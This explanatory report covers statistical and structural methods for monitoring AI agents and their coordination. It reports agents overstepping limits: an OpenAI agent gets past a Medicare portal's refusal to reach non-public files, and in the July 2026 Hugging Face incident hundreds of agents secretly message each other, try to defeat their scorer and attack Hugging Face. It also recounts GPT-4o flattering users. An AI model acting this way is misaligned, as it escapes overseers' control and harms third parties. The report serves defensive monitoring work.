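During a training exercise in June 2026, an OpenAI agent was looking for figures on public medical spending when the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, denied it access. According to BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal*, the agent then got around the restriction and opened files that were not public. The portal held aggregated statistics, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

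Chetan Arora, a software researcher at Monash University, told The Indian Express that a monitor should have treated the refusal and the second attempt as a warning sign. Services routinely refuse requests and most successful requests are harmless, so neither step stands out alone and the monitor has to connect them.

For the refund agent, the shop could check the ten steps after each refusal for a call that targets the same payment or record through a different tool, address or account. Repeating an identical call after a timeout should not count, since a timeout is a fault rather than a decision to refuse. Some alternative routes are correct, such as passing the case to an employee, so someone has to compare the new route with the agent's declared scope.

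Arora also warns of slow, persistent attempts that never look dramatic. If the agent tries to access a forbidden record once a day for a month, a ten-step window will show only one refusal each time, but a count of refusals for that record across runs would reach 30.

### Comparing two distributions

Suppose that in the reference month 70% of the agent's calls went to the order database, 25% to the payment service and 5% to customers' account histories. This month the shares are 60%, 25% and 15%. Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how far apart two such distributions are. If P is the old distribution and Q the new one, the first step is to average them:

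M = (P + Q) / 2

The divergence is then

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

where the sums run over the three tools.

| Tool | P | Q | M | P log₂(P/M) | Q log₂(Q/M) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order database | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.075 | −0.069 |
| Payment service | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Account history | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.10 | −0.050 | 0.088 |
| Sum | | | | 0.025 | 0.018 |

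Averaging the two sums gives about 0.022 bits. The measure runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 bit for distributions with no overlap. Unlike some simpler measures, it stays finite when the agent uses a tool that does not appear in the baseline.

The agent now consults account histories three times as often, yet the divergence of 0.022 bits looks negligible on that scale. To interpret it, the shop needs to know how large the divergence gets when nothing has changed. If it draws two samples of 100 calls from an unchanged agent, chance alone will produce 0.022 bits or more about one time in 20. With 2,000 calls in each sample, only one comparison in 20 will exceed 0.001 bits, so 0.022 would be strong evidence of a change.

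These figures assume independent calls from a stable service. In practice, calls within one conversation depend on each other, and customers ask for different things on Mondays and after a sale. The shop should therefore compute the divergence for each ordinary day over a past period, for example 60 such days. If the highest value was 0.009, the shop should investigate a value of 0.022. If every Monday reaches 0.03, the shop has to compare each Monday with earlier Mondays.

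Divergence is a poor detector of rare new actions. If the agent starts using a new tool in 0.1% of its calls, the divergence rises by only 0.0005 bits, which ordinary variation would mask. A list of actions seen for the first time catches this immediately. A high divergence also does not mean that the agent is at fault, since it may consult more account histories because more customers ask about old orders.

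### Adding up small deviations

A daily comparison with a fixed alarm limit can miss a small but lasting change, because no single day looks remarkable. Factories have dealt with this problem since the 1950s by using CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. The shop first converts each day's value x(t) into a distance from the baseline, measured in standard deviations:

z(t) = (x(t) − baseline average) / baseline standard deviation

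It then keeps a running total that starts at zero:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + z(t) − k)

An alarm goes off when S exceeds a limit h. Each day's update subtracts the allowance k, often 0.5, so that ordinary fluctuations do not add up. S can never fall below zero, so a long quiet period does not offset a later rise.

Suppose the agent tries another route after a refusal in 2% of refund cases on average, with a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points from day to day. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, nine days could look like this.

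| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| z | 0.3 | −0.8 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 0.7 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| S | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 3.9 | 4.5 | 5.5 |

The alarm comes on day 9, although the share never rose above 2.8% and no day was even two standard deviations from the average.

This total detects only increases. To detect decreases, the shop runs a second total with −z(t) in place of z(t). With both totals running on independent, normally distributed data, a false alarm occurs about once in 465 observations (about once in 930 for one total alone). A lasting shift of one standard deviation sets off the alarm after about 10 observations on average. An alarm triggered by a single value three standard deviations from the original mean would take about 44 and would give false alarms slightly more often.

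Lowering h to 4 shortens the average delay to about 8 observations but causes a false alarm every 168 observations. With daily data and h = 5, one metric gives a false alarm about every 15 months. If the shop follows 20 unrelated metrics, it will get a false alarm about every 23 days.

Real data will usually produce more false alarms. Busy days tend to follow busy days, so deviations add up faster than they would if days were independent. The baseline average is also only an estimate, and 30 days of data leave it uncertain by about 0.18 standard deviations. If the estimate is too low by that amount, the time between false alarms from the upper total falls from about 930 days to about 230. The shop can check the false alarm rate by running the rule over old records from a period with no known change, and can raise h if the alarm goes off too often.

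### Slow change that moves the baseline with it

Many monitoring tools recompute the baseline continuously, for example from the past 30 days, to keep up with seasons and new products. A slow change in behaviour then becomes part of the baseline. Suppose a metric rises by 0.01 standard deviations a day. The average of the past 30 days lags 15.5 days behind, so each new value is only about 0.16 standard deviations above it, however long the rise continues. After a year the metric has moved by 3.65 standard deviations, but each day's value still looks normal. The same rise measured against a fixed baseline would push S above 5 by about day 82, even without random variation.

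An agent's powers can grow this way. Arora describes agents that gain access to more tools and systems until they do far more than anyone originally approved, with no single moment that looks like an incident.

A fixed baseline has the opposite weakness. After a refund policy change, it would keep raising alarms about behaviour the shop wanted. It is probably best to keep two baselines, a moving one for sudden changes and a fixed one from the last version that somebody reviewed and approved. The fixed baseline should change only when a person decides that the new behaviour is acceptable and records why.

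### Grouping conversations to find unforeseen uses

The features so far describe how an agent works, but what people use it for can also change. The shop cannot count a type of request that it has not thought of. Clustering, which groups records by similarity without predefined categories, can reveal such requests.

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that does this for conversations with Anthropic's Claude models. A model first answers a question about each conversation, such as what task the user wanted done. Software turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together. The k-means algorithm then groups the embeddings. It starts with k centres, assigns each embedding to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its embeddings, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. A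 model names each group and arranges thousands of groups under a few dozen headings for an analyst to browse.

Anthropic has used Clio to find patterns that are not visible in any single conversation. One large group of conversations came from many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of these conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but an investigation found that the accounts were coordinated, and the company removed them. In October 2024, Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a computer, and it ran Clio on its computer-use sessions to look for risks that earlier tests had not covered.

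Anthropic also used the system to check its existing detectors. For each group of conversations, Tamkin and colleagues compared how often the safety classifiers raised a flag with how concerning another model judged the conversations to be. The two measures mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. Where they disagreed, the classifiers had flagged advice on job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters, and had often missed translations of sexually explicit text.

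In a test with 19,476 artificial conversations, Clio assigned 94% to the right general category, compared with 5% for guessing. The researchers had chosen those categories in advance, so the test shows that Clio can recover known topics. Clio may find unexpected ones less reliably. A run on 100,000 conversations cost an estimated $48.81. At that price, the shop could process its 20,000 daily conversations for just under $10.

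Tamkin and colleagues state that Clio is not useful for rare behaviour. If the shop sorts a day's conversations into 200 groups, each will hold 100 on average, and a new behaviour that occurs twice a day will go unnoticed in one of them. To protect privacy, Clio's general reports also omit groups that come from too few accounts, although Anthropic does not apply this rule in its safety investigations. The shop could partly compensate by having someone read the conversations that lie farthest from the centre of any group.

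Anthropic renamed its Clio system Anthropic Insights in August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Clio* (2024). In a trial described by Anthropic (2026), three outside research groups used it to study about 250,000 conversations each, without access to the conversations themselves. The results varied with the wording of the questions, and errors were hard to catch because nobody could read the conversations. The groups had tested their questions on a public collection of chats, but some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on real Claude traffic.

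A reworded question, or a new version of the model that answers it, can look like a change in what customers do from one month to the next. The shop should keep the question and the model fixed, or run the new combination on last month's conversations before comparing the months.

### Repeating the same tests

The shop can use fixed probes to tell whether its agent or its customers have changed, which it cannot tell from production statistics alone. A probe is a test case that the shop runs repeatedly with the same message, tools and simulated database. If tool shares in production shift but the probe results do not, the customers have probably changed. If both shift, the agent, its instructions or the model behind it has changed. Rao and colleagues call for repeated testing after release to complement pre-release tests, though they do not set out a procedure.

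Probes can also reveal new abilities if some of them are tasks the agent currently fails or avoids. In one probe, the simulated payment service could reject a refund, and the test would record whether the agent stops or tries something else. Suppose the agent stopped in all 100 earlier runs but offers a voucher in 3 of this week's 20 runs. If three such runs were scattered at random over all 120, they would all fall in the latest 20 only about 0.4% of the time. But if the shop has 50 probes, a result like this will sometimes occur by chance, so the sensible next step is to run the probe another 100 times.

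The shop should run its probes after every known change and also on a schedule, because the provider may alter a model without changing its name. It should keep the probes out of the agent's instructions and examples, since they can't properly test an agent that has seen the answers. Even a well-kept set covers only situations that somebody imagined, and the model may recognise some probes as tests. A probe that the agent always passes can reveal a decline but no further improvement, so the set also needs harder cases.

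### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel anger and urge impulsive actions. The update had given positive results in both OpenAI's offline evaluations, which are fixed tests without real users, and its A/B tests, which are trials with a small share of users.

Expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI set their concerns aside. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, OpenAI had asked its testers to focus on tone and style and had not explicitly told them to look for sycophancy. After complaints from users, the company began to withdraw the update on 28 April, three days after its release.

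OpenAI later concluded that its offline evaluations had not been broad or deep enough to catch the problem and that its A/B tests had lacked the right signals. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, an earlier OpenAI post on the case, attributes the problem to the company focusing too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

A CUSUM on user ratings would not have helped much. If the ratings moved at all, they went up, and few teams investigate an unexpected improvement. The case is a good reason to run the CUSUM in both directions and to investigate sudden rises in satisfaction. It also suggests measuring satisfaction again after some weeks, when users have had time to act on the advice.

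A fixed probe could have measured the flattery directly. A tester gives the model the same weak business plan twice, once as the user's own and once as a stranger's, and asks for a score out of ten. If the user's plan scores 0.5 points higher than the stranger's before an update and 2 points higher after it, the model has become more inclined to flatter. But someone would have had to think of testing for sycophancy first, and the testers' vague discomfort was a reason to start looking.

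After the episode, OpenAI said it would treat behaviour problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as grounds to block a release even when the metrics look good, which addresses the decision that went wrong in April. It also said it would add an optional early phase in which users could try a model and comment on it, give more weight to spot checks and hands-on testing, and improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, and OpenAI learned of the fault from public complaints within days. The shop could not rely on complaints to reveal a fault, especially one that pays customers too much.

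### Tests of anomaly detectors on agent traces

An anomaly detector combines many features into one score and flags runs whose score is unusual. Pathak and colleagues tested several detectors on traces from two systems, a stock market assistant with three agents and a research and writing assistant with nine. They varied the users' questions, the instructions and the underlying models, then labelled a trace as anomalous if it left the expected path, contained an error or called any agent or tool more than once.

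| Detector | What it learns from | Accuracy, stock assistant | Accuracy, writing assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | Labelled normal and anomalous runs | 98% | 95% |
| SVDD | Normal runs only | 96% | 90% |
| k-means | Runs without labels | 85% | 83% |

SVDD draws a boundary around the normal runs and flags whatever falls outside it. It is the most relevant of the three for unforeseen behaviour because it needs no examples of faults.

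These scores come from an unusually easy setting. More than 60% of the traces were anomalous, so a detector that flagged everything would be right more often than not. The published counts for the stock assistant add up to 4,725 traces, but the paper gives a total of 4,275. Many anomalies are also obvious from the features, because the labelling rule counts any repeated call as a fault and the number of steps is one of the inputs. The refund agent would break that rule whenever a customer asked about two orders.

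On the stock assistant's test set, SVDD caught 96% of anomalies and, judging by its published precision, wrongly flagged about 3% of normal runs. At the same rates, in a service where 1% of runs are faulty, fewer than one in four flags would be correct. SVDD also missed all 13 anomalies that XGBoost missed. The anomalies SVDD missed were mostly short runs that took a wrong path without repeating a step or causing an error. Pathak and colleagues regard these runs as the clearest examples of silent failure, so the detectors were weakest on the cases that ordinary monitoring also misses.

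In *LumiMAS*, Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues (2025) used autoencoders to detect anomalies in seven applications. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses a record and then tries to rebuild it. When trained only on normal runs, in this case more than 2,000 per application, it rebuilds unusual ones badly, so the size of the error serves as the anomaly score. One autoencoder used operational features such as duration and token counts, another used embeddings of the agents' text, and a third combined the two. Each test set contained 100 normal runs and 100 with a planted attack or an induced fault.

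The combined detector was right in 75% of cases on average. It caught 77% of the anomalies and wrongly flagged 27% of the normal runs. Its accuracy varied widely with the type of fault. It was 94% when a malicious web page trapped an agent in a loop, but 48%, no better than chance, when an attacker had planted false information in a database that the agents relied on. For biased answers, the detector's accuracy was 66%, compared with 91% for a judge model that read the text.

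In the shop, a false-alarm rate of 27% would mean more than 5,000 false alerts a day. Solomon and colleagues cut the rate by about 60% by having a second model classify each flagged run, but that would still leave more than 2,000 false alerts a day. The detector takes only 0.057 seconds per decision, so it could run on every conversation. It needs retraining when the agents get different tools, so a company that changes tools often may never collect enough normal runs to retrain it.

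Naagarajan and Streif asked how much such detectors add to very simple signals. They used 660 runs of an agent serving simulated airline and shop customers. Only 64 of the runs succeeded. They report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5.

| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Internal activations of the model | 0.787 |
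| Number of steps | 0.716 |
| Length of the transcript | 0.640 |
| Embedding of the text | 0.551 |
| Judge model, one prompt | 0.433 |

Counting a run's steps worked better than comparing its text with that of successful runs. The text comparison's score also depended on which model played the customer. It was 0.805 with GPT-4o in a related experiment and 0.547 with a different model. Results from simulated customers may therefore be weak evidence about real ones.

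The best signal came from activations, the numbers inside the model as it runs. Companies that rent a model through an online service usually cannot read these. Even this signal's score fell to 0.624 on failures that involved no tool error. If the detector is set to flag 10% of successful runs, its published precision implies that it catches about 63% of failures. One alert in four is then correct if 5% of runs fail, and about one in 17 if 1% fail. Naagarajan and Streif conclude that such a monitor should rank runs for human review, not replace it.

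### A million runs with 100 faults

The shop's agent completes a million conversations in 50 days. Suppose 100 of them contain a serious fault, and a detector catches 90% of faults with a false-alarm rate of 1%. It will raise 90 correct alerts and 9,999 false ones from the other 999,900 conversations, so fewer than one alert in 100 will be correct. Improving the detector would mainly require lowering its false-alarm rate.

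| False-alarm rate | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 90 | 100 | 47% |

Perfect sensitivity, by contrast, would add only ten correct alerts to any row.

At a rate of 1%, reviewers would face about 200 alerts a day. At three minutes each, these would take ten hours to read, and finding one fault would take a reviewer more than five and a half hours on average. People who see a hundred harmless cases in a row tend to stop reading closely. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, point to cybersecurity, where analysts receive thousands of alerts a day and 71% of those in security operations centres report burnout.

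A common response is to check in stages. A quick test covers every run, a slower one examines only the runs the first flagged, and people read those that the second also flags. Suppose the second stage is a judge model that recognises 90% of faulty runs and clears 98% of sound ones. Of the 10,089 alerts from the first stage, it passes on 81 correct ones and about 200 false ones, so 29% of the runs reviewers read now contain a real fault. It also misses nine faults that the first stage caught. These figures hold only if the two stages make unrelated errors, and a strange but harmless conversation may well confuse both.

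Checking runs in stages also saves money. If the cheap test costs a hundredth of a cent per run and the judge costs two cents (assumed prices), judging a million runs costs $20,000, while the staged version costs about $300. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic used this method to cut the extra computation for one of its safety classifiers from 23% to about 1%. They also recommend basing the level of monitoring on the harm an agent could do rather than on the engineering budget. An agent that summarises meetings needs less checking than one that pays out money.

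A company can set the threshold according to how many cases its reviewers can read. If the shop's staff can read 60 cases a day, the software should give them the 60 with the highest scores, plus a few random ones to show what the ranking misses. Naagarajan and Streif add that a company could misuse a detector that is easy to run by finding failed runs and quietly discarding them. They recommend keeping the alerts in the audit trail, so that deleting or filtering them leaves a trace.

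A monitor can also check each action before the agent carries it out. The Indian Express describes such a design by the AI evaluation organisation METR, in which a model reviews every proposed action, pauses the run if the action looks harmful and asks a person to decide. This can stop a harmful payment that a later review would catch only after it was made, but false alarms interrupt customers. If each conversation has eight actions and the monitor wrongly stops 1% of them, it will interrupt about 8% of harmless conversations. METR also lists ways the check can fail, including actions that its criteria don't cover, actions the monitor never sees and reviewers who approve something they should have stopped.

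### How long detection takes

The detector's delay is only part of the time between a fault and its repair. In the Medicare case, the agent entered the portal in June, and OpenAI found out in August. The Australian government learned of it on 10 September, from a message to a general inbox. The government's own systems had not detected the access, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would examine why. OpenAI is now searching 50 petabytes of old data for similar incidents, reportedly at more than $500,000 a day.

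For a fault that repeats, the damage is roughly the number of cases per day multiplied by the number of days until the fault is repaired. Suppose the refund agent starts to make 80 wrong payments a day, which shifts a monitored metric by one standard deviation. CUSUM takes about ten days to raise the alarm, a reviewer gets to the alert two days later, and the repair takes another day. By then the shop has made about 1,040 wrong payments.

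Hourly data could shorten the first part, because ten observations would take only ten hours. But the same rule would then give a false alarm every 19 days instead of every 15 months, and hourly values are noisier, so the same fault would shift them by less than one standard deviation. More reviewers would shorten the second part. The shop can also limit the damage before anyone understands the cause, for example by capping the agent's total daily refunds and sending everything above the cap to an employee.

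## How to detect behaviour that arises between agents

A detector that scores one run at a time can pass every run even when the agents together do something nobody intended. Suppose the shop splits its 20,000 daily conversations among 100 copies of its refund agent, each of which may give an unhappy customer a 10-euro voucher. On an average day a copy gives out 20 vouchers, with a standard deviation of 4. One day, every copy gives out 21. The increase is only a quarter of a standard deviation for each copy, too small to justify an alarm, but it adds up to 100 extra vouchers, or 1,000 euros, for the shop. If the copies vary independently, the daily total has a standard deviation of only 40 (4 × √100), so the increase stands out at 2.5 standard deviations.

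Totals show only some group behaviour. The number of vouchers could stay the same while one copy starts telling the others whom to pay. The shop therefore also needs measures that relate the agents' records to each other.

### What to measure across agents

| Measure | How to compute it | A change it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Who communicates with whom | Count the messages between each pair of agents and compare with the pairs the declared scope permits | Copies of the refund agent start messaging each other |
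| Shared files and services | Match each entry an agent writes with later reads by other agents | Copies leave each other notes in customer records |
| Synchronised actions | Divide the variance of actions per minute by their average | All copies call the courier's service at once |
| Copied content | Find new phrases that appear in one agent's output and later in others' | A promise of compensation spreads from copy to copy |
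| Division of roles | Compute each agent's share of requests, approvals and assignments | One copy begins to assign work to the rest |
| Correlated errors | Correlate the agents' errors with each other | All copies misread the same date field |

A group of 100 copies has 9,900 possible one-way links (100 × 99). If the declared scope permits none of them, a single message between copies is a deviation, and the shop can recognise it without statistics.

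Agents can also communicate without a messaging tool. One copy might write "customer exaggerates" in a customer's record, and another might read it the next day and refuse a refund. The software can find this link only if the log shows which copies wrote and read each entry. Copies can't communicate through a refund policy that they all read but can't edit, although a mistake in it would affect them all.

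Synchronised actions can't be detected from a single copy's log. Suppose 100 copies each call the courier's service once every ten minutes. If they call at random moments, the service receives an average of ten calls a minute with a variance of about ten, so the ratio of variance to average is close to 1. If all 100 call in the same minute and then wait, the average is still ten, but the variance is 900 and the ratio is 90. In both cases, each copy's log shows one call every ten minutes. A rush of customers can also raise the ratio, so the shop should compare it with the ratio for the same hour on earlier days.

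Repeated content is harder to interpret because instances of one model often produce the same phrase independently. The evidence for copying is stronger if the phrase is absent from the baseline and appears only in the output of instances that had access to an earlier use of it.

Any measure computed for pairs produces many comparisons. The 100 copies form 4,950 pairs, and a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would flag about 250 of them by chance. It is better to test a few measures of the whole group first and look at pairs only when one of those measures changes.

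### How correlated errors undo averaging

Companies often run several agents on one question in the hope that their errors will cancel out. Suppose N agents each estimate something, and each agent's error has variance s². If the correlation between any two agents' errors is r, the variance of their average error has two parts. The N agents contribute N × s², the N(N − 1) ordered pairs contribute r × s² each, and averaging divides the sum by N²:

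variance of the average = s² (1/N + (1 − 1/N) r)

With 100 agents and r = 0.3, this gives s² × (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.3) = 0.307 s². About three independent agents (1/0.307) would do as well.

| Correlation r | Variance of the average of 100 agents | Equivalent number of independent agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 s² | 100 |
| 0.1 | 0.109 s² | 9.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.307 s² | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.505 s² | 2.0 |

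Adding agents hardly helps, because the equivalent number of independent agents cannot exceed 1/r. At r = 0.3, a thousand agents are equivalent to only 3.3 independent ones.

Correlated errors make majority votes less reliable in the same way. If five judge models are each wrong on 10% of cases and err independently, the majority is wrong on about 0.9% of cases. If all five instead make the same judgement, right or wrong, on a random 30% of cases, the correlation between their errors is r = 0.3 and the majority is wrong on 3.6% of cases, about four times as many.

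Correlation also weakens the voucher alarm. If the copies' daily counts have a correlation of 0.3, the standard deviation of the total is about 222 instead of 40, and 100 extra vouchers are less than half a standard deviation. An alarm limit that assumes independence would often give false alarms, and a limit corrected for the correlation would miss the increase.

The shop can estimate r by turning the formula around. If V is the variance of the daily average across copies, then

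r = (N × V/s² − 1) / (N − 1)

With thirty days of data, if the estimate of r is 0.3, the true value could lie between about 0.2 and 0.55, even if the days are independent. This r describes how the copies vary together from day to day on different cases. For a vote, the shop needs the correlation of errors on the same case, which it can measure only on cases where people have established the right answer. It can't use simple agreement instead, because two good judges agree mostly when both are right.

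### Coordination without messages

Agents can coordinate even if they have no way to communicate. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) gave groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents a guessing game. Each agent proposed a whole number, and the ten numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents did not know the group's size or each other's guesses. After each round, they learned only whether the sum was too high or too low.

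Agents do badly in this game when they all react the same way. Suppose the target is 300 and ten agents each guess 25, for a sum of 250. If they all respond to "too low" by adding 10, the sum rises to 350, and if they all then subtract 10, it returns to 250. To succeed, some agents have to change their guesses while others keep theirs.

Riedl ran 200 groups in each of three conditions. In the plain condition, agents received only the rules. In the second, each agent also received a persona with a name, occupation, personality and values. The third added an instruction to think about what the other agents might do.

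He used three main measures, all based on information theory. The first was the synergy in pairs, which is the information about two agents' next guesses that their current guesses provide only when taken together. The second was the group-level score that Riedl and Rosas also describe, here used to predict the group's error. The third compared how well three agents' guesses predict the group's next error with how well the best pair among them does. Because the games were short, he reduced each guess to "low" or "high" before calculating.

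The group-level score was above chance in all three conditions, and the combined evidence from all groups was very strong (p below 10⁻¹⁶). When Riedl tested each group separately, only about 3.5% had p-values below 0.05, which is no more than chance would produce. A weak effect spread over hundreds of groups can produce both results, but an operator with one group of agents would probably not have detected it with this test.

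Groups of three agents carried information about the next group error only when the agents were instructed to think about others, and even then the best pair supplied nearly all of it. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who has only enough data to study pairs. The agents took on more distinct roles when they were given personas, and still more distinct ones when the instruction was added.

Success rates did not differ significantly between the conditions. Neither synergy nor redundancy (shared information) alone predicted success, but groups with both did better. Riedl also estimated that the added instruction improved performance indirectly by raising synergy, though the effect was not quite significant (p = 0.053).

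He checked the findings against data in which he had shuffled which agent made which guess, or shifted the agents' histories in time to break the link between them. He also removed time trends and changed the formula for estimating entropy. Three of four other models, Llama 3.1 70B, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3, gave similar results, while the small Llama 3.1 8B mostly failed to coordinate. The results cover one artificial game and mostly pairs of agents, but they show that blocking messages between agents doesn't rule out coordination, since shared feedback can be enough. In the shop, that feedback could be a daily refund total that every copy receives.

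### What agents can observe of each other

Ilami and Heydari (2026), in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, varied how much agents could see of each other's past actions. Ten identical agents, all running the small model Qwen2.5 7B, played six games of 20 rounds and could not send messages. The researchers added between 0 and 90 observation links, each letting one agent see another's earlier moves, and ran 1,080 episodes.

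More observation between agents helped, or made little difference, in three games where copying others served the group, such as a game in which all have to choose the same risky option. It reduced the group's total payoff in three games where the individually attractive choice harms the group. In one of these, agents decide how much to pay into a common pot that benefits everyone, so each is tempted to let the others pay. The group did best in this game when there were no observation links between agents.

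The arrangement of links between agents mattered only in the harmful games. Every arrangement had 40 links, but the worst one split the agents into two densely linked halves with few links between them, which let bad behaviour become established within a half.

The division between helpful and harmful games held for all six, but with three on each side, a perfect split would occur by chance one time in 20. Each setting had only 12 repetitions, and Ilami and Heydari do not claim that other models would behave the same way. One of the helpful games was also designed to be insensitive to information.

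Their check on the mechanism would also work for monitoring. They tested whether agents changed their actions in line with the earlier actions of the agents they could observe, beyond the trend in the whole group, and found that they did in every game. The shop could run the same test on vouchers. If copies that can read other copies' decisions become more generous after seeing generous ones, while copies without that access do not, generosity is spreading between them. The shop could then stop copies from reading each other's decisions.

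### Roles and copied phrases on Moltbook

Moltbook is a discussion site where only AI agents can post, comment and vote. *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations* (Yee and Koh, 2026) studied an archive of 2.73 million interactions among 90,704 agents on the site from 28 January to 20 February 2026.

To find roles, Yee and Koh built a network of replies and mentions and described each agent by five numbers, including how many agents it addressed, how many addressed it, and how often it linked otherwise separate parts of the network. Clustering produced six groups. One contained 93.5% of the agents, which were barely active, while the three smallest groups together held 78 agents, most of them hubs. The clusters were well separated, but Yee and Koh acknowledge that this mainly reflects the gap between the active core and the large inactive group. A few hubs among many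 quiet members may be normal on an open site, but a hub would be more suspicious among the shop's 100 copies, which all have the same job.

To detect copied content, the study searched for phrases of two to five words that at least two agents had used, and treated the earliest post as the source. It found 10,323 cascades of phrases spreading this way, a few of them very large. The method probably overstates copying, because two-word phrases are often ordinary language and the cascades contain about 8.6 million "adoptions", three times the number of interactions in the archive. The data also don't show which model each agent used, so nobody can separate copying from phrasing that agents share because they run on the same model.

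Yee and Koh also modelled how repeated exposure affects adoption, but their results are hard to reconcile. In one model, the chance of adopting a phrase rises from under 1% without exposure to about 22% after 22 exposures. In the other, each further exposure is associated with a 47% lower rate of adoption. They see diminishing returns in both, but an operator could not use these estimates to set an alarm limit.

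Among 60,045 technical threads, 164 met the criteria for collaboration between at least three agents. Their quality was 0.88 standard deviations below that of single-agent threads of similar length in the same community. This suggests that collaboration made results worse, but according to the study, agents may have collaborated mainly on harder problems. The quality score is also narrow. It gives 70% of its weight to the presence of code, tests and valid Python, so a good answer in plain words would score poorly.

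### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

The largest documented case of unplanned behaviour between agents arose in an internal evaluation at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs it from the agents' messages and transcripts.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents to test models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether an agent can exploit a given flaw in a piece of software. The agents were supposed to work in isolation. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be exploited through the intended flaw. Agents with these impossible tasks began looking for other ways to get a passing score. The agents all installed software through the same internal service, which was not designed to hide users' activity from each other, and some used it to leave messages.

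About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. They shared findings, divided up the work and tried to learn how the automated scorer worked. On 11 July, their attempts to understand the scorer led about 700 of them to attack Hugging Face. Agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but joined because it might help the group.

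About 95% of the agents ran on one unreleased research model, so shared training may explain part of their similar behaviour. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that OpenAI had trained this model to be more persistent than others and to collaborate more with other agents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that a training run had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment when their normal tools failed.

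### Which signals would have stood out

Seventy thousand items among 1,200 agents is an average of 58 per agent, or about 12 a day. Most transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens, so someone reviewing a single agent could easily have mistaken a few dozen short entries for ordinary software installation, but the figures for the whole group look very different.

| Measure | What METR found | What isolation should have produced |
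|---|---|---|
| Who communicates with whom | Within three hours of the main board's first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages | No messages |
| Shared services | On 4 July, agents' traffic caused an outage of the software service | Ordinary downloads |
| Synchronised actions | On 11 July, the share of active agents attacking Hugging Face rose from about 20% to over 90% | Agents busy with unrelated tasks |
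| Copied content | Agents adopted the same opening letters for messages and reused each other's tools | Different texts for different tasks |
| Division of roles | One agent sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active | No assignments |
| Correlated errors | Agents shared the false belief that the scorer would read their transcripts | Varied errors |

The first signal would have been the most useful because it needs no statistical baseline. An alarm at the three-hour mark would have come about 50 hours before the first intrusion into Hugging Face's servers. Counting requests might not have worked, since 400 messages an hour could go unnoticed among the downloads of tens of thousands of agents. The software would have had to record which agent wrote each entry and which agents read it. METR later had to work out these links from the transcripts.

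The shared false belief also shows that a large group of agents may not correct its own errors. The agents had read in the ExploitGym paper how a scorer might check their work, and they spent days trying to defeat a check that OpenAI had not switched on. They did not correct the error in seventy thousand messages, because almost every agent that could have objected was a copy of the same model relying on the same source.

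According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, an internal OpenAI team noticed in late May that models were reaching the open internet. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, which staff traced to agents using an improvised message board, but the evaluation continued. After the outage of 4 July, OpenAI paused some evaluations, worked on the flaw that had given agents administrator access, and replaced the software service with a fresh copy, which erased the old messages. The new copy still let agents leave messages, and they were doing so again within about 20 hours of the restart. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a faster response. A check for links between isolated agents in the first hours after the restart would have shown that the repair had not solved the problem.

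### How far the investigation can be trusted

Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning and 1.2 million entries from the main message board, where agents had split files into many fragments. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

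To check how complete the data were, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that produced each one. They concluded that the data covered the agents responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity and included a little over 90% of the activity itself. The gaps came partly from system resets that erased parts of transcripts. A small share of the agents' communication also took place outside the board.

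OpenAI chose the period, 26 June to 13 July, and could remove non-public information from the report. METR states that nothing important to its conclusions is missing, except where noted. The agreed questions excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. The investigators could not run the main model themselves.

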